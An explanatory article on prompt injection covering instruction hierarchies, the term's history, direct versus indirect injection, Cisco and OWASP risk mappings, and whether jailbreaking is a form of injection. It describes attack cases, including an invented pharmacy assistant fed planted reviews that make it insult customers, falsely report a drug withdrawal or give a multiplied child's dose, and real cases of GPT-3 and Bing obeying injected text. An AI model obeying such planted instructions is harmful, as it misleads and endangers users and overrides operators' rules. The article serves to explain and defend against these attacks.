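# Prompt injection as a shared attack route behind many kinds of AI misuse

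## What is prompt injection, and which safeguards does it attack?

Prompt injection is input that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions against the intent of its developer or user. Language models are the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They produce text by continuing the text they receive, and companies now build them into shop assistants, email programs, search engines and coding tools. An attacker may type the input into a chat window or leave it on a web page for the model to read. Depending on the product, the same technique can make a model leak private data, abuse a customer, repeat a falsehood or recommend a dangerous dose of a drug.

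### What the model receives

A chatbot user sees a series of separate messages, but the model receives a single stretch of text. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct prompt injections, divides that text by origin. It begins with the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and which users do not normally see. The user's message comes next. The rest is data that the application fetches, such as documents, web pages, tool results and saved notes from earlier conversations. The model should follow the instructions in the system prompt and the user's message, and should treat the data only as material to work on.

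Before the model runs, software joins these parts into one sequence of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that the application stores the chat as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant. A template then turns the list into one sequence, often with special control tokens that mark where each role's text starts and stops. These markers are a convention that the model learns in training. Two models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, some models continue the user's message instead of answering it.

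OpenAI gives an example in the guide to its harmony format, which its gpt-oss models use. The input is a single string that starts with a system message giving the model's identity and the date. Next comes a developer message, which most people call the system prompt. It contains instructions to use a friendly tone and a list of available tools. The user then asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model writes a line of reasoning and a request to a weather tool. The application runs the tool, adds the result (sunny and 20 degrees) to the end of the string, and sends the whole string back to the model, which writes its answer. If the weather service had returned a sentence containing an instruction, the application would have added it in the same place.

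Model makers deal with this by ranking the sources. The harmony format ranks system text above developer text and developer text above user text, with tool output last. OpenAI's document on how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2025) also sets platform rules that neither developers nor users can override. Anthropic names three "principals" whose instructions count for its Claude models: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. Neither company includes people who write web pages among those its models should obey. Damianakis and Psounis, summarizing several companies' documents, say that web pages, tool results and uploaded files have no authority, even when they are worded as commands. In a successful prompt injection, text from a lower-ranked source overrides an instruction from a higher-ranked one.

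OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) illustrates the ranking with a maths tutor. The developer tells the tutor not to give answers away, but a student asks for the answer. The tutor should follow the developer's instruction by starting the factoring without revealing the answer. A model has to learn this behaviour from examples, because instructions and data are both just text in its input sequence.

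### Where the term came from

On 11 September 2022, the data scientist Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would abandon a translation task if the passage to be translated told it to ignore the task and output a silly phrase. GPT-3 still output the phrase after he added a warning to the prompt that the passage might contain such tricks. The programmer Simon Willison named the flaw "prompt injection" a day later. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, pointed out that developers were building products on GPT-3 by adding their customers' text to the end of their own instructions. He compared this with SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the visitor includes a command of his own.

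A program can prevent that by sending the database the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database never runs the input as a command. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. In April 2023 he added a note to his post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

On 15 September 2022 a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post about remote work. Users soon got it to repeat gibberish and disclose its instructions, and one got it to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. According to the timeline in IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, researchers at the company Preamble had found the weakness before Goodside and reported it to OpenAI in confidence in May 2022.

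### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In all of these early cases, the person using the model typed the attack, which is called direct prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described the other form, indirect prompt injection, in which a third party places the attack in content that the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a file. The paper demonstrated this on real products, including Bing's chatbot. The attacker needs no access to the victim's account and may never learn who the victim is.

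Greshake and colleagues listed ways to get injected text to a model. An attacker can put it on a web page, where it may be invisible to human readers, and wait for a search to bring up the page. He can also email it to someone whose assistant sorts the inbox, or hide it in an image. Or he can plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from somewhere else. In another route, a user copies a passage from the attacker's website and pastes it into the chat, unaware of what it contains. This is hard to classify as direct or indirect injection, because the user entered the text but a stranger wrote it and the user is the one harmed. The ranking by authority offers a way to handle this case since, as Damianakis and Psounis summarize it, text that a user merely quotes has no more authority than a web page.

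The same survey covers both forms with one definition. The system prompt is *s*, the user's message is *u* and the pieces of data are *d*. The attacker writes a text *x* and gets it into *u* (direct injection) or into one of the pieces of *d* (indirect injection). The model then produces a response *R*. A fixed yes-or-no test checks whether *R* achieves the attacker's objective *O* in breach of the rules in force, and the attacker looks for the *x* most likely to produce a "yes". In this definition, the attacker cannot see inside the model. He knows roughly what kind of product it is, such as a chatbot or an email assistant, but not the exact wording of its system prompt.

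The definition is in terms of probability because a model chooses its words partly at random, so the same text can work on one attempt and fail on the next. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email of this kind, which outside researchers reported in 2025. It looked like a routine note about a restructuring, but it told the reader's assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. In tests where the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails, the attack worked half the time.

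Some definitions of prompt injection don't require an attacker. In *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, counts a user's input as a direct injection if it changes the model's behaviour, whether deliberately or by accident. This suits developers who want a product to behave predictably, but an accident is not misuse, so the narrower definition that requires an attacker is more useful for studying misuse.

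Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce content that its safety training or usage rules forbid, for instance by asking it to play a character with no rules. Attackers can do this through prompt injection. OWASP calls jailbreaking a form of prompt injection, while Willison (2024) maintains that the two are not the same thing.

### The safeguards in the way

Developers put several safeguards between an attacker and a harmful result. In safety training, the model's maker rewards the model for refusing certain requests and for ranking instructions by their source. OpenAI trains on deliberately simple conflicts, such as one where a higher-ranking message allows only "yes" or "no" as answers and a lower-ranking message is designed to get a different answer. The product's developer writes system prompt rules in ordinary language. IBM gives the example of a translation bot whose system prompt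 forbids it to translate profanity. Filters are separate programs or models that screen the main model's inputs or outputs. Tool limits control which files the model can open, whether it can send an email, and whether a person has to approve an action first, regardless of what the model writes.

Of these layers, system prompt rules are the most exposed to prompt injection, because they are text in the same sequence as the attacker's text and work only as long as the model gives them priority. Safety training may still work after a rule fails, but it covers only what the model's developer considered harmful. For example, if an attacker instructs a shop's assistant to recommend a competitor, safety training against harmful content gives the model no reason to refuse, because the recommendation breaks only the shop's rules.

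A filter is separate from the model but has to classify the same text. IBM notes that filters which compare inputs with known attacks miss new ones and sometimes block innocent messages. OpenAI reports that programs which sort inputs into malicious and ordinary usually don't catch fully developed attacks. An email like the one about the restructuring contains no telltale string of characters, so a filter would have to detect the lie in it, often without information about the circumstances.

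Limits on tools do not depend on recognising the attack. OpenAI compares an AI agent, a model that can use tools, with a customer service worker who can grant refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so it uses a fixed program to cap the refunds. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP's 2026 list of risks similarly advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output may go.

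### An invented example: the pharmacy assistant

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chat assistant on its website to answer customers' questions about opening hours, products and how to take medicines. To answer, the assistant searches customer reviews on the chain's site and opens pages on other websites. The chain rents the model from an AI company and supplies a system prompt with instructions to be polite, take dosage information only from the approved leaflet and refer harder questions to a pharmacist. A filter checks the replies for abusive language. The assistant has no tool for placing orders or changing prescriptions.

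Someone with a grudge against the chain posts a review of a cough syrup that includes an instruction for any AI reading it to insult the customer. When a woman asks whether the syrup tastes bad, the assistant fetches the reviews and calls her an idiot. The attacker is the reviewer, the victim is the customer, and the attack has overridden the chain's instruction to be polite. Direct injection could produce the same insult. A bored visitor types the attack himself, gets the assistant to abuse him and posts a picture of the exchange. He is unharmed, and the victim is the chain, whose name is on the picture.

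Next, suppose the seller of a herbal remedy hides a line on his own product page instructing any AI to report, falsely, that the authorities have withdrawn a rival painkiller. A customer asks the assistant to compare the two products, and it tells her the painkiller has been withdrawn. The seller is the attacker, and his victims are the customer and the painkiller's manufacturer. He has chiefly overridden the customer's instructions, because she asked for a fair comparison and the chain may have no rule about this. IBM describes a milder version, in which a company hides text on its home page telling models to present its brand positively. If the seller's page had stated the falsehood and the assistant had repeated it, the customer would be just as badly informed, but the cause would be an unreliable source rather than prompt injection, because the seller would not have given the model an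 instruction.

The most serious case is a wrong dose. An attacker writes a page about a children's fever medicine and plants text in it that tells the assistant to multiply the dose and say the figure comes from the leaflet. A father asks the assistant how much to give his daughter, and the child is the victim. The attack overrides the chain's rule about leaflets and also the wishes of the AI company, if it trained the model to avoid dangerous advice. With direct injection, the attacker and the victim can be the same person. A customer who wants to take more than the leaflet allows types an attack to get past the rule and gets the dose he wanted, but he has still overridden the chain's instructions.

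Damianakis and Psounis distinguish what an injected text requests from how its author built and delivered it. The reviewer with a grudge, the herbal seller and whoever wrote the fever page could use nearly the same wording and change only the request. The chain's safeguards would not work equally well against all three requests, though. The filter for abusive language has a fair chance of stopping the insult, but it would not catch a polite sentence with the wrong number in it. Having no tool for orders and prescriptions doesn't protect anyone here, since all three attacks do their harm through the words of the reply.

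## Why do risk frameworks list prompt injection under so many harms?

Companies that build or protect AI products often work from a risk framework, a catalogue of what can go wrong. Many frameworks come with a mapping, a table that links their entries to those of another framework. Some of these tables list prompt injection alongside harms as different as harassment, fraud and self-harm. The clearest case is the *AI Security and Safety Taxonomy*, which Cisco, an American networking and security company, published in 2025.

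### Cisco's 2025 table

The table has 37 rows, one for each threat, and seven columns. Four columns name and describe a broad group of threats, such as "Safety Harms and Toxicity", and a particular threat within it, such as harassment. Another gives the type of risk, such as security or safety. Of the last two, one links the threat to OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of ten major risks in products built on language models, coded LLM01 to LLM10. The other links it to ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American research organisation MITRE maintains.

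These are the codes that Cisco gives to seven of the rows:

| Threat in Cisco's table | OWASP entry (2025 list) | ATLAS "external harms" |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | LLM01, prompt injection | Reputational, user |
| Hate speech | LLM01, prompt injection | Reputational, user |
| Self-harm | LLM01, prompt injection | User |
| Disinformation | LLM01, prompt injection | Societal |
| Scams and deception | LLM01, prompt injection | Reputational, user |
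| Financial harm | LLM01, prompt injection | User, financial |
| Hallucinations | LLM09, misinformation | User |

All twelve rows in the safety group, including profanity, violence and environmental harm, have the code LLM01. The rows for malicious software and social engineering, in the hacking group, also have it, as do the two rows for prompt injection itself. In total, LLM01 appears in 16 of the 37 rows, while no other OWASP code appears in more than five.

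In the mapping columns, LLM01 is a way of attacking a model, while the ATLAS codes belong to an entry called external harms, which covers damage outside the attacked system. Its subtypes are damage to an organisation's reputation, to its users, to society and to someone's finances. The harassment row therefore means that an attacker could use prompt injection to make a model harass people, which would hurt users and the company's reputation. The reviewer who got the pharmacy assistant to insult a customer is an example.

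A model can also be abusive without an attacker, but the row has no code for that. The omission seems inconsistent with Cisco's own definitions. Cisco's introduction to the table describes AI security as protection against unauthorised access or attack, and AI safety as preventing harm from an application's unintended consequences. Yet every row it marks as a safety risk carries the code for an attack.

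Hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as plausible, have the code for misinformation, while disinformation, which Cisco defines as false information "intended to mislead", has the code for prompt injection. The difference is presumably that disinformation requires someone who wants to deceive. Cisco seems to have pictured that person manipulating the model, although they could also simply ask a model to write the falsehood.

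Neither published copy of the table has a row for financial, legal or medical advice. The "financial harm" row covers losses from theft, fraud and similar acts, so a bad investment tip would not obviously belong there, and neither would the wrong dose that the pharmacy assistant gave to a father. The child would be in the same danger whatever caused the error, but a security team could file it under indirect prompt injection if an attacker had planted the number, and would file it under hallucinations if the model had made it up.

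### The December 2025 framework

Cisco published a much larger framework in December 2025. Amy Chang, who leads its AI security research, told Axios (*Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI*, 2025) that her team had found the existing frameworks insufficient. The team wanted one that both executives and security specialists could use. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject into two parts, attacks and harmful content.

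The part on attacks has four levels. The 19 objectives are what attackers want to achieve, the 40 techniques are methods of achieving them, and the 112 subtechniques are variants of the techniques. The fourth level is procedures, the exact steps and tools of a particular attack, which the team doesn't catalogue because they are too numerous and change too fast. Direct and indirect prompt injection are both techniques under the objective "goal hijacking", and disguising the injected instruction is a subtechnique of direct prompt injection.

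The part on content has 25 categories in five groups: safety harms, hacking, integrity compromise, intellectual property and privacy. Sixteen of the categories are safety harms, including harassment, hate speech, disinformation and self-harm. Chang and colleagues write that harmful outputs do not necessarily result from an attack, and they treat prompt injection as one way of forcing a model to produce them.

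Unauthorised financial, legal and medical advice now has its own categories under integrity compromise, alongside hallucinations and misinformation. Chang and colleagues describe this group as harm to trust and professional boundaries, as opposed to direct physical or psychological harm. The placement is debatable, because a wrong dose does direct physical harm. "Unauthorised" also suggests that even correct advice could count if the product had no permission to give it, which makes the categories better suited to managing a company's liability than to counting injuries.

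The three kinds of advice have Cisco codes but no OWASP codes in the report's list of identifiers. Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, the web page for the new version, describes mappings to OWASP, ATLAS and a taxonomy by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But neither the 2025 table nor the December report links unauthorised advice to LLM01.

The two parts also don't fully separate attacks from harms. The list of identifiers includes an objective called "Harmful / Misleading / Inaccurate Content", whose only technique is "Harmful Content". The subtechniques of "Harmful Content" are the 25 content categories, which make up more than a fifth of the 112 subtechniques. Unlike a disguised instruction, hate speech is not a variant of an attack method, so counting all 112 as attacks gives too high a number.

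Even so, the two parts allow a better kind of test. Chang and colleagues recommend testing combinations of techniques and content categories, for instance by checking whether various jailbreaks can force a model to produce each kind of content. Pairing direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking with each of the 25 categories would give 75 combinations. A model might refuse to produce hate speech under direct injection but still give medical advice when it reads an instruction to do so on a web page. The 2025 table cannot record that result, because it has one row for each harm and repeats the same code in many rows.

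Chang and colleagues warn that their list simplifies by putting each technique under one objective. In practice, a technique often serves several objectives or is one step in a longer attack. For example, they file prompt injection that spreads between agents under goal hijacking, but an attacker could also use it to steal data or to take over an agent with greater permissions.

### Where other frameworks put it

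MITRE's *ATLAS* groups attack techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage of an attack, such as getting into a system, avoiding detection or stealing data. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes the catalogue, lists prompt injection under "Execution", the tactic of getting something to run on the target system. Its *External Harms* entry lists the harms under "Impact", the tactic for disruption and damage. According to MITRE, an attacker may inject a prompt to produce harmful content directly or to gain a foothold for further steps. Because the injection and the harm have separate entries, an analyst can use both to describe an incident.

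ATLAS sorts harms by who or what suffers, and has no separate entries for hate speech, self-harm or medical advice. This is part of what Chang meant when she told Axios that popular frameworks lacked crucial elements. Her team's report compares frameworks on seven points. It rates ATLAS and OWASP "No" for content safety and NIST "Partial", and gives Cisco's own framework a "Yes" on all seven points. ATLAS does have this gap, but a vendor's comparison of its own product with others is weak evidence about their overall quality.

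NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal: to make a system unavailable, corrupt its output, extract private information or enable misuse. It lists indirect prompt injection as a means to several of these goals. NIST's 2024 guide to the risks of generative AI, AI 600-1, is organised by risk instead. It discusses prompt injection under information security, and has other entries for false statements, for hateful or violent content and for abusive content.

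IBM's AI Risk Atlas groups risks by where they arise. It lists prompt injection under the risks of a model's input, and toxic output and hallucination under the risks of its output. MIT's AI Risk Repository, a database of risks collected from many other frameworks, has a subdomain for security weaknesses and attacks that is separate from those for toxic content, false information and fraud. It also classifies each risk by its cause, including whether anyone intended the harm. An analyst can therefore distinguish a deliberate falsehood from an accidental one without assuming that the deliberate one involved prompt injection.

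Most of these frameworks list prompt injection in one main place, and none classifies it as a kind of harm. The same code repeats down a long column of Cisco's 2025 table only because Cisco matched a detailed list of harms to someone else's list of security risks.

### Three explanations for the repetition

One explanation is that the technique can serve many goals. Direct evidence supports this, independent of any framework's table. An attacker can use an injected instruction to request anything the model can write or do, as the three attacks on the pharmacy assistant illustrate. OWASP lists harmful content, unauthorised access and influence over critical decisions among the possible results. A Cisco blog post about a taxonomy of machine learning attacks links indirect injection to manipulation of information, data extraction, fraud and malware distribution, among other objectives.

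This can't be the whole explanation, because Cisco gives other codes to some rows where prompt injection could be the cause. An attacker can use injected text to extract a system prompt, but Cisco gives that row the code for system prompt leakage. The row for SQL injection describes prompts that trick a model into writing database commands, but it has the code for improper output handling. The off-topic row covers a model that someone "manipulated" into changing the subject, and it has the code for misinformation. Cisco seems to use LLM01 where OWASP's list contains nothing closer.

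Another possible explanation is that a short list forces unlike harms onto the same entry. OWASP's 2025 list has only ten entries, which are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, supply chain, data and model poisoning, improper output handling, excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs), system prompt leakage, vector and embedding weaknesses (which concern the databases a model searches for relevant text), misinformation, and unbounded consumption (excessive use of computing resources). None covers hateful, abusive or violent content, since OWASP wrote the list for people who secure software and didn't aim to classify everything a chatbot might say. Prompt injection is the natural choice for a harassment row because OWASP mentions harmful content as one result of it.

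An older table offers a test of this explanation. *AI Security Risks*, by Robust Intelligence, a start-up that Cisco bought in 2024, uses an earlier version of OWASP's list. That version had no entry for misinformation; the nearest was overreliance, which is about people trusting a model too much. Robust Intelligence assigned LLM01 to both toxic output and "factual inconsistency", its name for hallucinations. Cisco's 2025 table describes hallucinations in almost the same words but assigns them LLM09. The harm had not changed, but OWASP's list had gained an entry that fitted it better.

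That is good evidence that the available entries affect the codes, but not proof, because Cisco's staff may also have reconsidered the matter for their own reasons. They could have entered "N/A" in the OWASP column for harassment, as they did for "model vulnerabilities" and "data exfiltration". Presumably they preferred LLM01 because they knew that prompt injection can produce harassment.

The remaining explanation is that vendors connect every harm with prompt injection because they sell one control for all of them. Robust Intelligence had a product to promote, a filter called the "AI Firewall", and named it as a remedy in eleven of its fourteen entries. Cisco's 2025 introduction recommends its AI Defense product to readers of the table. *Security in the AI World* (Heary, 2025), a set of slides by a Cisco security architect, places the taxonomy between the public standards and the product's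 filters, which Cisco calls guardrails. One slide gives the aim of expanding the standards' definitions of threats "to fit customer and product needs".

But a wish to sell a product does not explain the choice of this code, because Robust Intelligence also recommended its firewall against denial of service and leaks of sensitive information, which had other OWASP codes. The idea of a single control is also too simple. Cisco's *AI Security in Practice* (2025), another set of slides, lists prompt injection among the guardrails for a model's inputs, and hate speech and specialised advice among those for its outputs. Cisco sells these controls together, but it does not expect a prompt injection detector to detect hate speech.

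The commercial interest is therefore documented, but its influence on the codes is conjecture. It more plausibly explains why Cisco wanted security and safety in one table than why so many rows are coded LLM01. The best explanation for the repeated code combines the other two: prompt injection can lead to all of these harms, and OWASP's list offered Cisco no better match for most of them. The first is well documented, but the second is inferred from the pattern of codes, because the table gives no reasons for individual choices.

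Codes from a ranked list also go out of date. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is still first in the 2026 list, but misinformation has moved from ninth to seventh. Vector and embedding weaknesses are now ninth, so a company that looked up Cisco's code for hallucinations in the new list would find advice about those instead.

### What the mappings are used for

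A mapping saves work for organisations that have to satisfy several standards or turn a list of threats into tests and controls. Chang and colleagues also want organisations to use common labels when they report incidents, so that two companies can recognise that they have suffered the same kind of attack. They also suggest a legal use. The Budapest Convention, an international cybercrime treaty, requires its members to outlaw illegal access to computers and interference with data and systems, and the team presents goal hijacking as an AI-specific example of these acts.

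Announcing Cisco's role as a technical contributor to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, Chang, Anderson and colleagues explain that risks in Cisco's framework correspond to particular requirements in the standard. They connect direct prompt injection with three of these: third-party testing of how well a system withstands attacks (B001), detection of adversarial input (B002) and real-time filtering of inputs (B005). To protect its assistant against direct injection, the pharmacy chain could look up the technique in Cisco's framework and find these three requirements.

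Safeguards against prompt injection cover only part of what the AIUC-1 standard addresses. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that contributes to the standard, describes safeguards against prompt injection and jailbreaking as part of its security domain, while harmful outputs fall under safety and hallucinations under reliability. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the standard calls for outside evaluators to test for offensive content, angry responses, deception and high-risk advice. It also calls for safeguards against outputs outside a product's purpose, such as healthcare advice, and for alerts that send high-risk outputs to a person for review.

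A pharmacy chain that filtered out every injected instruction would still have to meet these safety requirements, because its assistant could give a wrong dose in reply to an honest question. LLM01, which appears next to harassment and self-harm in the OWASP column of the 2025 table, identifies only one route to those harms. The chain could mistakenly conclude from the table that an injection filter would remedy both. A mapping to a control also doesn't show that the control works. Chang, Anderson and colleagues write that the three requirements mitigate direct injection, but they report no test of how many attacks get through.

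The number of rows with a given code doesn't measure how often an attack occurs either. Sixteen rows carry LLM01 because of how finely Cisco divided the harms. If Cisco had merged hate speech, harassment and profanity into one row, the count would have fallen to fourteen without any change in what attackers do. OWASP's ranking is also a poor measure of frequency, since it put prompt injection first again in 2026 despite what Infosecurity Magazine calls a relatively low number of recorded incidents. MITRE's ATLAS gives each technique a maturity label, which describes how far the technique has progressed towards real use, not how often it is used. In the 2026 data, direct injection is rated "Realized" and indirect injection only "Demonstrated".

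A harm can also carry the code for prompt injection, LLM01, without depending on prompt injection. MITRE's entry on phishing with deepfakes, which are AI-generated imitations of real people, refers to a reported fraud against the engineering firm Arup. Criminals imitated its finance chief in a video call, and the firm reportedly lost $25 million. Cisco's 2025 table would class this as "scams and deception", with the code LLM01. MITRE files it under phishing because the criminals used AI to deceive people at the firm and didn't need to inject instructions into anyone's model.

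## Is jailbreaking a kind of prompt injection?

Cisco's 2025 table has a single code for prompt injection, but security specialists disagree about whether the term includes jailbreaking. The definition affects how much misuse a researcher can attribute to prompt injection.

### Four definitions

In its 2025 entry on prompt injection, OWASP describes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the attacker's input makes the model "disregard its safety protocols entirely". One of its nine example scenarios uses a well-known jailbreaking method, a meaningless-looking string of characters that gets a model past its safety measures. In another, an attacker alters a document so that an assistant that retrieves it gives misleading answers. However, OWASP says that rules in the system prompt and checks on inputs can reduce prompt injection, while preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates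 to the model's training. Its list of related MITRE techniques also has separate codes for jailbreaking, direct injection and indirect injection.

OWASP's 2026 edition, published in August, still treats jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI products, OWASP now classifies it as a subset of direct injection in which the attacker wants the model to violate its safety protocols. Under this wording, a web page that makes an assistant drop its safety rules is an indirect injection but not a jailbreak.

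Willison set out the opposing view in a March 2024 post. He defines prompt injection as attacking an application by joining untrusted input to a trusted prompt its developer wrote, and jailbreaking as trying to get past the safety measures built into the model itself. By these definitions, tricking a model with no system prompt into giving a forbidden recipe is only jailbreaking, because there is no trusted prompt to join the input to. An attack can also be prompt injection without being jailbreaking, such as making a translation app talk like a pirate, which no safety measure forbids.

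Willison's test is harder to apply to a product like ChatGPT, where some of the safety rules are in the system prompt. His example is ChatGPT's image generator, whose prompt contained many restrictions on what it could draw. A user who overrides one of those restrictions has joined untrusted text to trusted text and also got past a safety rule. Willison accepts the overlap: "Sometimes you can jailbreak a model using prompt injection." An outsider who sees only the result often can't tell whether the user overrode a rule in the prompt or got past the model's training.

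IBM also calls the two "distinct techniques" but divides them differently. It says that prompt injection disguises malicious instructions as ordinary input, that jailbreaking makes a model ignore its safeguards, and that either can help the other succeed. IBM counts rules in the system prompt as safeguards, so a user who talks its translation bot into translating profanity has jailbroken it. By Willison's definitions, the same user has carried out a prompt injection, because the ban on profanity is in the developer's prompt, not the model.

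NIST (2025) classes both direct prompt injection and jailbreaking as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's main user. In direct prompt injection, the user's instructions are added after more trusted ones, such as a system prompt. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". The profanity case meets both definitions, because direct prompt injection is defined by what the text is added to and jailbreaking by what the attacker wants.

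In an earlier edition, NIST titled the whole section "Direct Prompt Injection Attacks and Mitigations", and Willison complained that NIST had misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The section has a new title in the 2025 edition, but the old usage remains in places. For example, in its advice on defences, NIST still describes safety training as a way to make harmful capabilities harder to reach "through direct prompt injection".

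Some specialists have changed their minds, including Schulhoff (2024), who wrote in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* that he had always thought of jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. He dropped that view after a discussion on X involving Goodside, Willison and Greshake. According to Learn Prompting, the teaching site that published his post, Goodside had presented an attack that used invisible text, and another user questioned whether it was prompt injection.

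### Who attacks, and what for

The definitions mix the question of who the attacker is with the question of what he wants. The table below separates them, and each cell has one example each of harassment, disinformation and bad advice. "Forbidden content" means output the model should refuse to produce for anyone, such as a threat. In a hijacked task, the assistant does something other than the job its developer or user gave it, although the words might be acceptable elsewhere.

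| Attacker | Wants forbidden content | Wants to hijack a task |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Gets a chatbot to write threats to a classmate; to write a fake news story it had refused to write; to explain how to abuse a medicine | Gets a shop's assistant to be rude and posts a picture of it; gets it to announce a product recall that never happened; gets a recipe assistant to give tax advice |
| A third party | Plants text that makes an assistant threaten its reader; that makes it spread a racist conspiracy theory; that makes it recommend an obviously lethal dose | Plants text that makes an assistant rude to customers; that makes it report falsely that a rival's painkiller has been withdrawn; that makes it give a plausible but wrong dose |

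All four sources would call it prompt injection when a third party hijacks a task. They would mostly use the same term when a user hijacks one, as in the early attacks on GPT-3. They mainly disagree about users who try to get forbidden content. OWASP calls this prompt injection, while Willison calls it jailbreaking unless the user does it by overriding a developer's prompt.

A third party can also try to get forbidden content from a model. Real Python, a site for programmers, points out that text planted by an attacker can use the framing of a jailbreak. In a 2023 talk, Willison showed an example in which hidden text on a web page gave Bing's chatbot a new identity and told it to answer any message, however unethical, and the chatbot complied. The attack used indirect injection to jailbreak the chatbot.

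Bad advice appears on both sides of the table because only some of it is easy to recognise. A model with good safety training has a reason to refuse to recommend a lethal dose, whoever asks, but much less reason to refuse to give a child's dose of fever medicine, even if an attacker has supplied the number. False statements can be hard to recognise too, since a made-up recall notice looks like a real one. Most serious harassment, by contrast, is recognisable from the words alone.

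### How researchers sort the attacks

Far more research concerns jailbreaking than prompt injection. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, surveyed 932 papers on attacks against language models, published from 2023 to the first half of 2026. The researchers used a language model to extract the attacks, then merged duplicates that had different names, which left 2,521 distinct attacks. They classed methods of getting past a model's safety training as jailbreaking, and attacks delivered through external data as prompt injection.

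They found jailbreaking attacks in 712 papers and prompt injection attacks in 192, and a paper could count towards both. The papers described 1,350 distinct jailbreaking attacks and 267 distinct prompt injections. People checked 200 of the model's classifications and found 92% correct. Only two of the 16 errors put an attack in the wrong broad category, so misclassification is unlikely to explain the fivefold difference in distinct attacks. But the figures only measure what researchers write about, so they can't be used to infer what attackers do. They also depend on a database of papers owned by the company Promptfoo, which has not published formal criteria for including a paper.

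Iyer and colleagues separately sorted 507 types of attack by target and technique. Of the 49 types that used indirect injection, 45 were meant to take over a system or its tools, four to disrupt a service, and none to get past safety training. They classed an attack as one on safety training if it succeeds through harmful output, and as hijacking if it needs the model to take an action. The planted texts in the pharmacy example do their harm through the assistant's words, so they don't clearly fit among the 49. The Bing demonstration was an attack of this kind, so the gap doesn't mean that such attacks are impossible.

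Researchers' tests are divided the same way. HarmBench, a set of 510 harmful behaviours for testing jailbreaks, covers only attacks on safety training. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which have 1,054 and 629 test cases, cover indirect injections that hijack an agent or steal data. HarmBench shares no combination of target and technique with the other two, so a developer whose model does well on it has learned little about how the model will treat an instruction hidden in an email.

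*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) presents another taxonomy, which covers only indirect injection and classifies the injected instruction together with the user's task and the system it enters. For example, a document might ask the reader to send the finished report to a certain address. An agent asked for a summary should treat that sentence as something to summarise, but the sentence is a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. The sender can also matter, since an email asking for details of a company's share offering may be an ordinary request from a colleague or an attack by an outsider.

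The taxonomy has nine dimensions, each with two categories. Four concern the injected text: whether it is in one piece or several, whether the user can see it, whether a person could understand it without decoding, and whether it takes effect only under some condition. The other five are whether the system trusts the source, whether the instruction is on the same topic as the user's request, whether it changes the agent's memory or settings, whether it changes the choice of tools or only the content, and whether the user's original task still gets done.

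In these terms, the page with the wrong dose of fever medicine is an on-topic injection from an untrusted source. It changes only the content of the reply, and the father still gets an answer to his question. The review that made the assistant call a customer an idiot disrupted the task, because the customer never found out how the syrup tasted. A defence that looks for replies unrelated to the question might catch the insult but miss the wrong dose. None of the nine dimensions covers how harmful the requested content is. Hate speech and a false claim about a painkiller could get the same nine labels, so a developer who wants to know whether a model would refuse one more readily than the other has to record the kind of harm separately.

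### What depends on the choice

Under the broad definition, the claim that prompt injection is a shared route to many harms covers most deliberate attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. It doesn't cover attackers who change the model itself, for example by altering its parameters to remove its refusals, which NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention. It also doesn't cover people who ask for something harmful and get it, because they have no safeguard to defeat.

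NIST gives the broad claim some support. It observes that ways of circumventing restrictions are often the same across models and kinds of misuse, so it classifies them without specifying the misuse. But the claim is close to true by definition. A person with no access to a chatbot's inner workings can only influence it through its input, so nearly every successful attempt will count as prompt injection.

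The narrow definition makes the claim more informative but limits it mainly to cases where a third party deceives a user through the user's own assistant, or where a user overrides a developer's instructions. A teenager who jailbreaks a chatbot and sends the resulting threats to a classmate has used AI to harass her, but no third party has misled the person using the chatbot. Under the narrow definition, the prompt injection code in the harassment row of Cisco's table would not apply to him.

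The broad usage suits a team protecting a product, because the team has to deal with hostile text whatever its author wanted, and the methods of jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. Willison himself says that attacks developed for jailbreaking can break defences against prompt injection, particularly those that use AI to detect it. A team that gave the two problems to different people could easily overlook an attack that combines them.

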